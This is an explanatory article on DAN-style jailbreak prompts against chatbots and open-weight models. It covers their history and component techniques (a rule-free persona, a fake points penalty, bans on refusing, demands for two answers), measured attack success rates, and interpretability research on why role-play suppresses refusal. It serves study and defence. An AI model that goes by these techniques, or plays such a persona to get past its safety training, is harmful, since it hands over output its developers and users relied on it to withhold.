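# DAN-style jailbreak prompts and the resistance of open-weight AI models after release

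## Open-weight models, refusals and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI language model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. One well-known family is named after DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". The user pastes in a ready-made text that tells the model to play a character described as free of the model's rules, then addresses the request to that character. This takes no special software and no knowledge of how the model works.

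People can try a DAN-style prompt on any chatbot, but it matters particularly for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's own service. The best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts. Jailbreaking a downloadable model can therefore produce more useful output than it used to.

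This topic covers how people build and share DAN-style prompts, why models remain vulnerable to them after their weights are released, and what testers have measured, especially on models whose developers published no attacks of their own before release.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred runs. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers that set how strongly the units of its network affect one another. The larger of the two open-weight models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 116.8 billion parameters.

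Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. This stage is called pre-training. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given, and it is not reliably helpful or careful. Given a question about picking locks, it might produce an answer, five more questions, or a page of a crime novel.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes a typical sequence in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The developer first trains the model on a small, high-quality set of example answers. People then compare alternative answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Further training adjusts the first model's weights so that it produces answers the second model scores highly. The part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests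 is called safety training. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to refuse requests for illicit advice, among other things, and to resist jailbreaks.

A refusal, like any other reply, is a continuation that training has made likely. Safety training makes a refusal very likely after a harmful request but doesn't guarantee one, because changing the preceding text can change the odds. The model also keeps most of what it learned in pre-training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Some developers therefore filter the pre-training data instead, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss with material on biological and other weapons.

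Developers also collect successful attacks and train the model to refuse them. They need a specific example of a failure before they can train against it, so this defence lags behind new attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a "cat and mouse" game in which each update fixes known weaknesses and people then look for new ones.

### System prompts and outside filters

Most people use AI models only through a system that somebody has built around them. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other parts. Two of those parts matter for jailbreaks.

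A system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A bank might use one to tell the model that it is a financial assistant and should keep its answers short. The system prompt can also list topics to refuse. But the model receives the system prompt and the user's message as a single sequence of text, and NIST traces many security problems in language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data. The system prompt takes priority over the user's message only to the extent that the model has been trained to give it priority.

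OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on examples in which messages from different sources conflicted, teaching them to put the system message above the message of the developer who builds an application, and the developer's message above the user's. The two models resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models. They generally did worse than o4-mini on tests of whether a user could override the system message, and OpenAI could not say why. It warned that developers using gpt-oss may be less able to stop jailbreaks through the system message than OpenAI is with o4-mini.

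An outside filter is a separate program that screens a model's inputs or outputs. It is usually a classifier, a model trained to sort text into acceptable and unacceptable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that traditional classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples and usually have to be retrained when the policy changes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of open-weight models that instead classify text according to a written policy they are given, so the operator can change the policy without retraining them.

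Filters that read only a model's output help against DAN-style prompts because they never receive the text about the character with no rules. They receive only the answer, which is no less dangerous when written in a character's voice. But the protection is far from complete. NIST cautions that attackers can also target the filters, and that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards.

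### Who controls the safeguards

Whether a system prompt or a filter stands in the way of a jailbreak depends on who is running the model. The term "open-weight" does not settle this, because it describes what the developer has made available and leaves open how a given person gets to it. (Nor does it mean "open source". Meta's Llama models are open-weight, but their licences carry restrictions and Meta does not release the training code.)

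A developer that runs a model on its own service writes the system prompt, decides which filters run and sees the traffic, though business customers who connect through its programming interface can usually add their own instructions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that this control lets the developer update the filters, watch for patterns of misuse, cut off a customer or shut the system down. When a new jailbreak starts circulating, the developer can respond the same day without changing the model.

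People can also use an open-weight model through another company that has downloaded the weights and sells access to them. That host and the firms that build applications on top of it then control the safeguards. The host sets the system message, the application builder adds a lower-ranked developer message, and either can install filters. OpenAI designed the ranking of messages in gpt-oss so that hosts and application builders could each set guardrails at their own level. It also told them that they might need to add safeguards to match the protection on its own products. According to its help pages, OpenAI does not serve the gpt-oss weights through ChatGPT or its API, so nobody uses these models behind OpenAI's own filters. The same jailbreak could get different results from the same weights on two hosts if only one of them screens the output.

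A user who runs a private copy of an open-weight model can write the system prompt or leave it blank, and decides whether to install any filters. Ordinary buyers can get the necessary hardware, since the smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory and the larger on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Shipping a filter with the weights does little to stop a determined user. Casper and colleagues call such external tools "trivial" to disable for anyone who holds the model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same point about content filters. The only remaining obstacle is the safety training inside the weights, and the developer cannot recall the copy or patch it remotely.

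A claim that a model "resists jailbreaks" is therefore incomplete unless readers know which of these set-ups the tester used. A good result on a developer's own service may depend heavily on filters that people who download the model will not run.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

NIST classifies a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the system's main user and enters hostile text to get around restrictions on the model's output. It places DAN under role-play, alongside other manual methods such as telling the model not to refuse or putting the request into code.

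Prompt injection works through material that the model reads during a task. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant to summarise a web page where the owner has hidden a line telling any AI reader to forward the user's email. The attack works if the assistant treats that line as an instruction, and the user has no part in it. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and observes that it often harms the user.

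People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote a post to separate the terms after seeing people say "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. NIST's vocabulary blurs the distinction because it includes "direct prompt injection", in which a user's instructions compete with the system prompt, as they can in a jailbreak. A useful way to tell the two apart is to check whether the hostile text came from the person using the model or from a stranger whose document the model read.

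A downloaded filter can protect an open-weight model against prompt injection if the operator wants that protection. For example, a company that runs a private copy to sort its mail has every reason to keep the filter on. The same filter can be useless against someone who runs a private copy in order to jailbreak it, because that person would want to switch it off.

A DAN-style prompt does not change the model's weights, so the next conversation starts with the safety training intact. Someone who has the weights can instead train the refusals away, which NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight and closed models can both be vulnerable to jailbreaks; tampering is an additional problem with open weights.

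### Red-teaming and the two rates

Red-teaming means attacking a model deliberately to find its failures. The attackers may be the developer's staff, outside specialists or other AI models, and they may work by hand or run thousands of stored prompts. Red-teaming counts as published if the developer has made its methods and results public by the time of release. When OpenAI launched gpt-oss, it published a model card with results for refusals and known jailbreaks. It also described retraining the larger model for harmful purposes to see how dangerous it could become. It reported that outside reviewers of that exercise made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11 of them. A developer that publishes nothing of the kind may still have tested its model, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

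Such tests usually produce two percentages. The direct-request rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers when asked plainly, with no jailbreak. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share counted as answered under attack. Some tests count attempts instead of requests. Every test needs a judge to decide what counts as an answer, which may be a person, another model or a list of telltale words.

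Suppose a tester gives a model 100 harmful requests. Asked plainly, the model answers 2 and refuses 98, so its direct-request rate is 2%. The tester then puts the same DAN-style prompt before each request, and the model answers 60, which is an attack success rate (ASR) of 60%. The model would have answered at most 2 of those 60 without the prompt, so the prompt overcame at least 58 of the 98 refusals. If the model had answered 55 of the requests when asked plainly, an ASR of 60% would reveal very little about the jailbreak, because the model was already refusing fewer than half of them. ASR also depends on the choice of requests, the number of tries and the strictness of the judge, so figures from different tests are seldom comparable.

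OpenAI tested gpt-oss on requests for disallowed content, both with and without known jailbreaks. For the jailbreak tests, it used a method called StrongReject, which inserts a known jailbreak into requests from the refusal tests, and graded the responses with the same automated graders. OpenAI reports the share of responses that were *not* unsafe, so a higher score is better. On the standard set of disallowed requests without jailbreaks, its recent models score so close to the maximum that the company planned to stop publishing the results and had already built a harder set from longer, more realistic conversations. The standard scores no longer do much to distinguish OpenAI's models from one another.

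## How a DAN-style prompt is built

A prompt is DAN-style if it gives the model a character said to be free of the model's rules and if the text describing that character can be reused unchanged with different requests.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, collected 448 jailbreak prompts of various kinds from forums, code repositories and chat servers. The prompts averaged 293 words, while the harmful questions the researchers attached to them averaged between 7 and 16 words, depending on the subject. The question is therefore a small part of what a jailbreaker sends, and in a DAN-style prompt much of the rest describes the character.

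### The parts and their purposes

A 22-year-old college student named Walker posted the original DAN prompt to Reddit in December 2022, according to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023). Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* credits a different Reddit user with the first guide. Walker told ChatGPT to pretend to be another AI, called DAN, and answer as that character. Later authors kept the role-play but changed the character. Vice reported in February 2023 that people were also using personas called PACO and Based. Some authors gave the character a temperament. In BetterDAN, a variant used as a test prompt in *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), the character enjoys other people's suffering.

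Walker then wrote that DAN had escaped the usual limits on AI and did not have to follow the rules, a claim that a harmful request later relies on. He also claimed that DAN could browse the internet, tell the time and pass on unverified information. A prompt can't give a model a web connection, so the model could only make something up. An answer in DAN's voice can therefore break the rules and still be worthless, like one that predicted, to the minute, when AI would escape human control.

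The original prompt also demanded two labelled answers to every question, one from ordinary ChatGPT and one from DAN. This format was probably meant to let the model give its trained refusal under the first label and still answer under the second. It also lets the user see at once whether the DAN character changes the answer.

Walker's last device was a reminder that he would tell ChatGPT whenever it broke character, and that it should then correct itself. The model has many chances to return to its usual manner in a long conversation, and the reminder lets the user object without pasting the whole prompt again. In one early screenshot, ChatGPT added the reminder to the end of its own answer.

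DAN 5.0 later added the pretend penalty. It gave the character 35 "tokens", which here are points in a game, not the pieces of text that a model processes. Each refusal took away four, so the character would run out and cease to exist at the ninth. Users could not carry out this threat. The game makes refusing look like a losing move and lets the user respond to a refusal with a threat, which is more forceful than a reminder.

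Many versions also forbid the model to refuse, apologise or add warnings. NIST counts this ban as a separate technique, so a full DAN prompt combines several attacks, and "role-play" describes only the main one. Not every version has every part. BetterDAN, for example, has the reminder and the ban on refusing but asks for only one answer.

Yu and colleagues changed the parts of a prompt one at a time to see which mattered. The prompt, AIM ("Always Intelligent and Machiavellian"), is closely related to DAN and has the model play an amoral character who answers questions from Niccolò Machiavelli. It was the strongest of four prompts that had worked well across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2. Renaming the model's character made little difference. Removing the language that made the character immoral and lawless cut the success rate by almost half, and so did removing the statements that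 it never refuses. Removing the demand for detail mostly made the answers less detailed. The researchers tested only requests for misinformation, and they counted anything short of an outright refusal as a success, even if it contained nothing useful.

In *JailbreakLens*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) sorted the sentences of an earlier collection of prompts by function. In prompts built on character role-play, 208 of 530 sentences described the character, and most of these descriptions presented it as free of ethical limits. Only 35 sentences repeated earlier instructions. In a case study on GPT-3.5, a security researcher deleted the components of a strong prompt one at a time. Removing the character description weakened the prompt by far the most, and he found similar results with several other prompts. This was one person exploring a piece of software, so it is weaker evidence than Yu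 and colleagues' test, but it supports the same conclusion. Neither study separates the effect of the character from the effect of its exemption from ethical limits, so a character without that exemption might have no effect.

### What successive versions added

Within days of Walker's post, some users found that ChatGPT refused certain questions even as DAN, and that reminders no longer helped. They suspected that OpenAI was blocking the prompt. Reddit users rewrote it until it worked again and numbered the new versions like software releases.

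Know Your Meme dates DAN 2.0 to 16 December 2022, a day after the first guide, and describes it as a patch for problems with the original. Around version 2.5, prompt writers noticed that some words in their prompts, such as "inappropriate", made ChatGPT drop the character. DAN 3.0 followed on 9 January 2023, around the time OpenAI was cracking down on jailbreaks. The prompts' tone became more controlling with each patch.

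DAN 5.0 appeared on 4 February. Its author, the Reddit user SessionGloomy, started from the opening of DAN 2.0 and added the points game because users had found that asking ChatGPT to "pretend" was no longer enough. DAN 6.0 and SAM ("Simple DAN") followed three days later. According to Inverse, SessionGloomy's later DAN Heavy banned stock apologies and told the model to invent information instead.

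Prompt writers made these changes to fix particular failures, adding pressure to stay in character after ChatGPT slipped out of it and banning apologies after it apologised. ChatGPT could also stay in character and still refuse a request. In February 2023, a Vice reporter got it to play DAN, then asked for the worst word it knew and for a government secret. It refused both requests as DAN. Getting a model to accept the role is therefore a poor measure of whether a jailbreak has worked.

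The writers' aims help explain why their prompts were so general. Walker told Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, that he spent about an hour and a half testing his prompt and meant DAN to be neutral, unlike the "evil" versions of ChatGPT that others were making. SessionGloomy wanted to see whether the filters would fail and how popular the post would be. The person who wrote DAN 6.0 told Vice that he wanted to expose political bias in ChatGPT. They wanted a character that would answer anything, and none of them described starting from one forbidden question. Other people could use that character for their own purposes.

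### Liu and colleagues' test of 78 prompts

Feng and colleagues analysed the earlier collection from *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to classify and test jailbreak prompts systematically. Its prompts came from Jailbreak Chat, a website that claimed to have the largest collection of ChatGPT jailbreaks. Starting with prompts from 11 February 2023, Liu, Deng and colleagues reviewed the entries manually and kept those designed specifically to get past ChatGPT's safeguards. By 27 April they had collected 78.

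Three of the researchers classified the prompts independently, beginning with eight patterns from an existing guide. They compared results, merged some patterns, created others and sorted everything again until they agreed. They ended with ten patterns in three broad types:

- Pretending changes the setting of the conversation but keeps the question. The user might give ChatGPT a character to play or present the question as part of an experiment.
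- Attention shifting changes the task as well. The user asks for a translation, the next part of a text or the output of a program, and the forbidden answer comes out as part of the result.
- Privilege escalation is a claim that the restrictions are off, for example because ChatGPT is now in an administrator's mode or is simulating a superior model.

One prompt could belong to several types. Pretending appeared in 76 of the 78 prompts, privilege escalation in 14 and attention shifting in 5. Liu and colleagues attributed the imbalance to pretending being easier, since almost anyone can set up a pretence, while a translation attack requires knowing two languages. DAN counts as pretending because it asks the model to play a character, though the character's supposed freedom from the rules partly resembles privilege escalation.

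The researchers wrote five questions for each of eight kinds of use that OpenAI's policy prohibited. They added each of the 40 questions to the end of each of the 78 prompts and ran every combination five times on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The 31,200 queries cost $402.21. The researchers judged the responses by hand.

By the paper's counts, the prompts succeeded in 87.2% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 74.6% on GPT-4, although its text attributes the higher figure to GPT-4. Both figures overstate the prompts' effect because ChatGPT answered every question on two subjects, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, with or without a jailbreak. Without those two subjects, jailbreaks still raised the share of requests GPT-4 answered from about 5% (8 of 150 direct requests) to 66%.

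Success rates also varied by pattern. Prompts that simulated a jailbreaking process had the highest rate, 93.5%, but over only 400 attempts. Character role-play reached 87.4% over 14,000 attempts. Prompts that hid the question in a program had the lowest rate, 69.0%, partly because ChatGPT sometimes explained the code without answering the question.

Liu and colleagues also compared four versions of DAN, with 200 attempts each. The last column below excludes the two subjects that ChatGPT never refused, assuming that the 200 attempts were the 40 questions asked five times each.

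| Version | Date in the paper | Successes out of 200 | Successes out of 150, without the two unrestricted subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN 5.0 | 25 February 2023 | 93 | 43 |
| DAN 7.0 | 25 February 2023 | 196 | 146 |
| DAN 8.6 | 25 February 2023 | 197 | 147 |
| DAN 9.0 | 6 March 2023 | 200 | 150 |

Liu and colleagues' explanation for DAN 5.0's poor score was that OpenAI had become aware of the earlier patterns and begun to block them. DAN 5.0 had worked for many users when it was new. Because all four versions were tested in the same period, the results can't show whether newer versions did better because they were better written or because they had been public for less time. The dates in the paper are little help, because DAN 5.0 was on Reddit three weeks before the date given for it, which may be when somebody uploaded it to Jailbreak Chat.

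Yu and colleagues found much lower success rates with their larger collection of prompts. Prompts that had the model simulate another AI succeeded in about 27% of attempts on average, and role-play prompts in about 24%, even under a generous definition of success. Yu and colleagues used different prompts, questions and judges from Liu and colleagues, and also tested PaLM-2. Liu and colleagues' percentages come from one set of prompts tested on two models in the spring of 2023, so the perfect score for DAN 9.0 may not hold on other models.

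The researchers also ran a small trial on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, an early open-weight model from Meta. Every attempt succeeded, but they found nothing in the models to block prohibited requests, so the trial did not really test jailbreaking.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

A novelist who asks a model for a scene in which a burglar boasts about his career is not jailbreaking it, because the model would write that scene anyway. The request becomes a jailbreak if the burglar's speech has to include working instructions that the model would refuse to give directly. It is a DAN-style prompt only if the user also has the model play a burglar to whom the model's rules don't apply, in a text that works for other requests too. A story written around a single question is a different kind of jailbreak.

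A DAN-style prompt combines a persona with an exemption from the model's rules. A company that gives its chatbot a name, a cheerful manner and a fictional past can use the persona without the exemption. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write a character with no rules into the system prompt, so a persona's presence there doesn't rule out a DAN-style prompt.

A prompt that invents a developer mode is harder to classify. The user tells the model that it has a special setting in which the content policy no longer applies. Liu and colleagues classified their example as privilege escalation, and it was one of only two prompts in their collection that involved no pretending. Yu and colleagues put a pretended "superior mode" in the same broad category as a made-up AI model. Under the definition used here, a prompt that only claims such a mode is not DAN-style, because the model is still supposed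 to be itself. If the user also gives the mode its own personality, the prompt is effectively DAN-style.

A DAN-style prompt gives the model a role to play. A user who falsely claims to be a police officer or an OpenAI engineer gives a role only to himself, so the claim isn't DAN-style. AIM gives roles to both the user and the model, and it qualifies because of the model's role.

Some prompts describe a world without laws and name nobody in it. Yu and colleagues call this an imagined scenario and distinguish it from a defined persona, though they count both as role-play. The character doesn't need a name, since renaming it had little effect in their test. Such a prompt is DAN-style only if it gives the model a part to play. Casting the model as an unnamed machine with no restrictions qualifies, but asking it to narrate events in a lawless country does not.

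### Other kinds of attack

People write DAN-style prompts in ordinary language, so any reader can see their purpose. Machine-optimised strings, by contrast, come from an automated search. NIST describes methods in which software tries many inputs and keeps those that bring the model closer to a chosen result, such as a reply that begins by agreeing. Some of these methods guide the search with the model's internal calculations, which requires access to its weights. The attacker doesn't need to invent a role-play scenario and may not know why the resulting string works.

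A basic DAN-style prompt leaves the question in plain words and changes only the text around it. In an encoded request, the attacker disguises the question, and may put it into a cipher, break up the sensitive words or translate it into a less common language, hoping that safety training covered that form poorly. Someone who has trained the refusals out of a model does not need a special prompt.

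Attackers can also have one AI model write prompts for use against another. If such a prompt gives the target model a character without rules, it is still a DAN-style prompt, so authorship doesn't reliably show which prompts are DAN-style. A user can also combine methods, for example by assigning a character in plain English and then putting the request in code.

### What became of the form

By 6 February 2023, two days after DAN 5.0 appeared, Reddit users were asking whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to reject the name DAN. Consistent with that, Feng and colleagues later found that GPT-3.5 tended to fully refuse prompts in which "DAN" or "AIM" was prominent. But a name is easy to replace, and Yu and colleagues noticed that many DAN variants differed only in the character's name and worked about equally well.

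Researchers still use the old prompts as test material. A 2025 defence study, for example, included BetterDAN. In current attacks, the persona is more often combined with other techniques. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) list it in *AI Security Leaderboard* among 67 techniques that testers can combine, as an addition to an attack that uses something else to carry the harmful request. They expect exact copies of public prompts to work less well because developers patch the widely circulated ones, so they adapt the underlying methods instead. Developers do not always patch these prompts, however. The safety research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that a jailbreak shared on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, worked unchanged on its successor, V4-Pro.

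## Why role-play gets past safety training

A developer can train a model to refuse one DAN prompt without fixing the weakness behind it. Researchers first looked for that weakness by studying how models are trained and attacking them where the training seemed likely to fail. Since 2024 they have also measured what happens inside open-weight models during jailbreaks, and altered those internal processes to see whether the refusals return.

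### Conflicting aims and narrow coverage

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations that later studies still use. The first is that the goals a model is trained on can conflict. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. A jailbreak creates a situation in which refusing means disobeying instructions or continuing the text in an unlikely way. The DAN prompt, one of their examples, contains many instructions for playing the character and a request for an answer under DAN's label. A refusal is an unlikely continuation after that label.

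The second explanation is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can process. A large model can learn to read an encoding from its pre-training text, but if its safety training includes no refusals of encoded requests, it may follow them. This explains encoded requests better than DAN-style prompts, which state the request in plain words. A similar gap might still contribute to DAN's success if safety training included few harmful requests addressed to fictional characters.

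Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including a plain-request control, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming and labelled the answers by hand. The table gives some of the results.

| Method | GPT-4: requests answered | Claude v1.3: requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| AIM, the amoral character related to DAN | 75% | 0% |
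| Many unrelated requests, as a distraction | 44% | 47% |
| Several techniques combined, without a persona | 94% | 81% |
| At least one attack works | 100% | 100% |

AIM did about as well on another 317 requests that the researchers had not seen when they designed their attacks, succeeding on 86% with GPT-4 and again on none with Claude. Wei and colleagues saw signs that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. That training seems to have been too broad, since Claude also refused a harmless request put through the same role-play prompts. Claude was still vulnerable to other attacks, and for every request in the first set, at least one of them worked.

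Two comparisons support the conflict-of-aims explanation more directly. Rules against apologising and refusing got GPT-4 to answer 25% of the requests, but reversing the rules reduced this to zero. A prompt asking GPT-4 to play a character called Evil Confidant failed on every request when it was in the user's message, but succeeded on 53% when it was the system prompt. The most likely reason is that models learn to give system prompts more weight, which anyone running a private copy can exploit.

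Wei and colleagues could not inspect these closed models and acknowledged that their confirmation was indirect. Their explanations are also broad enough to fit most jailbreaks after the fact. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) makes a narrower prediction from the second explanation: a model that resists several techniques separately may still fail when an attacker combines them, because safety training did not cover the combination.

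### Recognising harm without refusing

As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can average the activations for two kinds of prompt and treat the difference between the averages as a direction. They can then measure how far a new prompt's activations lie along that direction, or push the activations along it while the model is running, which is called steering. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so this evidence comes from open-weight models.

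*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identified a direction that controlled refusal in a range of open chat models. It was less clear whether the direction represented refusal itself or a concept such as "harm" or "danger", and the difference turned out to matter for role-play.

*Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) compared 100 harmful prompts with 100 harmless ones in three Llama chat models and Google's Gemma-7b-it. Lin, He and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and reduced them to the two dimensions along which the prompts varied most. The harmful and harmless prompts formed separate clusters in the Llama models but were poorly separated in Gemma. They then added prompts from three automated jailbreak methods.

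Successful jailbreaks generally lay closer to the harmless cluster than failed ones. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the centre of the original harmful requests was 85 units from the centre of the harmless cluster. For GCG, a method that searches for machine-optimised strings, the distance was 73 units for failed attacks and 46 for successful ones.

This is only a correlation, because an attack could succeed for another reason and shift the activations as a side effect. Lin and colleagues therefore changed the attacks to target the shift directly. GCG's success rate on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose from 26% to 62%. The same change did little for AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten jailbreaks, and on Gemma it cut AutoDAN's success rate from 60% to 46%. The researchers attributed this to AutoDAN's reliance on random search. Their explanation is plausible, but the causal evidence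 remains mixed.

The study also provides little evidence about handwritten DAN prompts. Lin and colleagues analysed the activations produced by other kinds of attack and used one DAN prompt only as a baseline. It succeeded on less than 2% of requests with the Llama and Gemma models and on about 10% with Vicuna, another open-weight model.

Later work suggests that DAN suppresses a model's refusal more than it makes a request look harmless. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identified a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's assessment of harm. *HARC* (2026) measured both signals under attack and found that DAN suppressed the refusal signal while the model was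 reading the prompt but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR, in which an AI model writes the jailbreaks, had the opposite effect. Under DAN, both signals were strong once the model had begun answering, but that was too late to redirect the answer.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reported an earlier result that fits this account. The Evil Confidant jailbreak succeeded on 97% of attempts with Qwen 14B, although it seemed to reduce the model's harmfulness signal less than other jailbreaks did.

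Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied role-play more closely. They wrote four role-play texts and put harmful requests into them, along with harmless requests on the same topics. Averaged over the four texts, refusal rates in four open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families fell from between 41% and 99% to between 0% and 10%. (In three of the models the comparison also removed a standard system message, so role-play may not account for the whole drop.)

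They then measured how strongly the models' activations distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. When role-play overcame a refusal, the distinction kept 75–80% of its usual strength at the words of the request, but only 9–14% at the tokens that introduce the model's answer. When the model still refused despite the role-play, the distinction kept 26–30% of its strength at those tokens. So the models still detected the harm in the request, but this had much less influence on how the answer began.

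To test for cause, Chowdhury and colleagues edited the activations at the start of the answer without changing the prompts. The best edits restored every refusal, but the researchers had derived and tested them on the same requests. On new requests, edits that undid the effect of the scenario or the instructions reduced harmful answers in all four models when the prompt had no persona. The results were less consistent with a persona.

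These experiments go beyond correlation, but the edits were crude. One made Gemma refuse harmless requests 87 percentage points more often. The experiments showed a way to control refusal, but they did not isolate how role-play affects it.

The start of an answer doesn't always determine whether the model complies. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a developer-mode prompt that led a model to open with a refusal and then give a jailbroken answer. The original DAN prompt encourages the same sequence by asking for two answers.

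### The Assistant Axis

A weaker refusal signal could be part of a wider change in which the model stops writing as its usual character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that pre-training lets a model imitate many characters and post-training teaches it to play one of them, a helpful and harmless assistant. They studied the open-weight models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

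The researchers had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average across all roles from the average for the model's default behaviour. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, tracks how far the model has moved from its default character. It closely matched the main way the roles differed from one another, with reviewers and consultants towards one end and bards and ghosts towards the other.

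Lu and colleagues then ran 1,100 combinations of a persona jailbreak and a harmful question. The models gave harmful answers to 65–89% of them, compared with 0.5–4.5% when given the questions alone. Steering the models towards the assistant end significantly reduced harmful answers. Refusals rose only slightly, because the models usually still discussed the subject but gave harmless advice instead. Steering the other way increased harmful answers a little.

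Constant steering can damage a model's ordinary answers, so the researchers also tried activation capping, which holds activations at a threshold only when they drift too far from the assistant end. They applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and reported no capping results for Gemma. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

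Limiting drift from the default character reduced the harm, which is good evidence that drift contributes to persona jailbreaks. But drift doesn't explain all of their success, since the success rates before capping imply that more than a quarter of the jailbreaks would still have worked with it. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and threshold using results from these same tests, so capping might work less well on new prompts.

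Distance from the assistant also only partly predicts harm. In a separate experiment, the models first played a role and then received a harmful question. Their position on the axis correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. Leaving the default character makes harmful behaviour possible, and the new character affects whether it happens.

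In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) looked for a trait that might affect refusal more directly. They extracted a direction for a compliant character in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that was nearly unrelated to the Assistant Axis. Steering Llama along this direction cut its refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. However, only 42% of the resulting answers counted as bypassing the safeguards, while 56% were incoherent or gave only part of what the request asked for.

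Zhong and Li report that removing the direction brought refusals back to 96.8%, but they removed it at the same layer where they had just added it, which largely cancels the intervention. Removing it two layers later, a better test, restored refusals to 86%, while removing a random direction had no effect. The experiment shows that a compliant character can suppress refusal in these models. It doesn't establish that DAN-style prompts work this way, because the researchers changed the activations directly and used no jailbreak prompt.

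*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used a role-play attack on Falcon-Mamba-7B, which, unlike most language models, is not a transformer. The attack still succeeded 38% of the time after the researchers strengthened the refusal signal, and 79.5% after they suppressed the persona signal. With both changes, it succeeded 17.5% of the time. In this model, persona and refusal appear to be partly separate problems. The two signals were related differently in the transformers the researchers examined, so the result may not apply to transformers.

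### How much a persona adds

Lu and colleagues took their personas from *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023). In that study, GPT-4 invented characters likely to comply with a particular kind of request, such as a propagandist for disinformation, and wrote the prompts for playing them. The researchers tested 43 categories of harm and collected 1,935 answers from each model under attack. With these personas, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.23% to 42.48% for GPT-4, from 1.40% to 61.03% for Claude 2, and from 0.23% to 35.92% for the open-weight Vicuna-33B. The true rates were probably higher, because the automated judge missed about a third of the harmful answers in a sample labelled by hand.

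The result for Claude 2 is striking because its predecessor, Claude v1.3, had refused every request under AIM. The studies used different prompts and requests, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but resistance to well-known characters evidently didn't protect Claude 2 from tailored ones. Shah and colleagues' characters had a reason to want what the user wanted. DAN isn't tailored in this way, so these results don't measure how well DAN works.

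The study also didn't separate the persona's effect from that of the rest of the prompt. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, which tested personas alone and with other jailbreak methods. Their software repeatedly combined and reworded character descriptions, keeping those that produced the fewest refusals. The table shows the results for 520 harmful requests to GPT-4o-mini. The rewording in the last two rows is a separate method that makes a request seem innocent.

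| Prompt | Refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 98.7% | 4.8% |
| Persona only | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| Rewording only | 59.8% | 48.1% |
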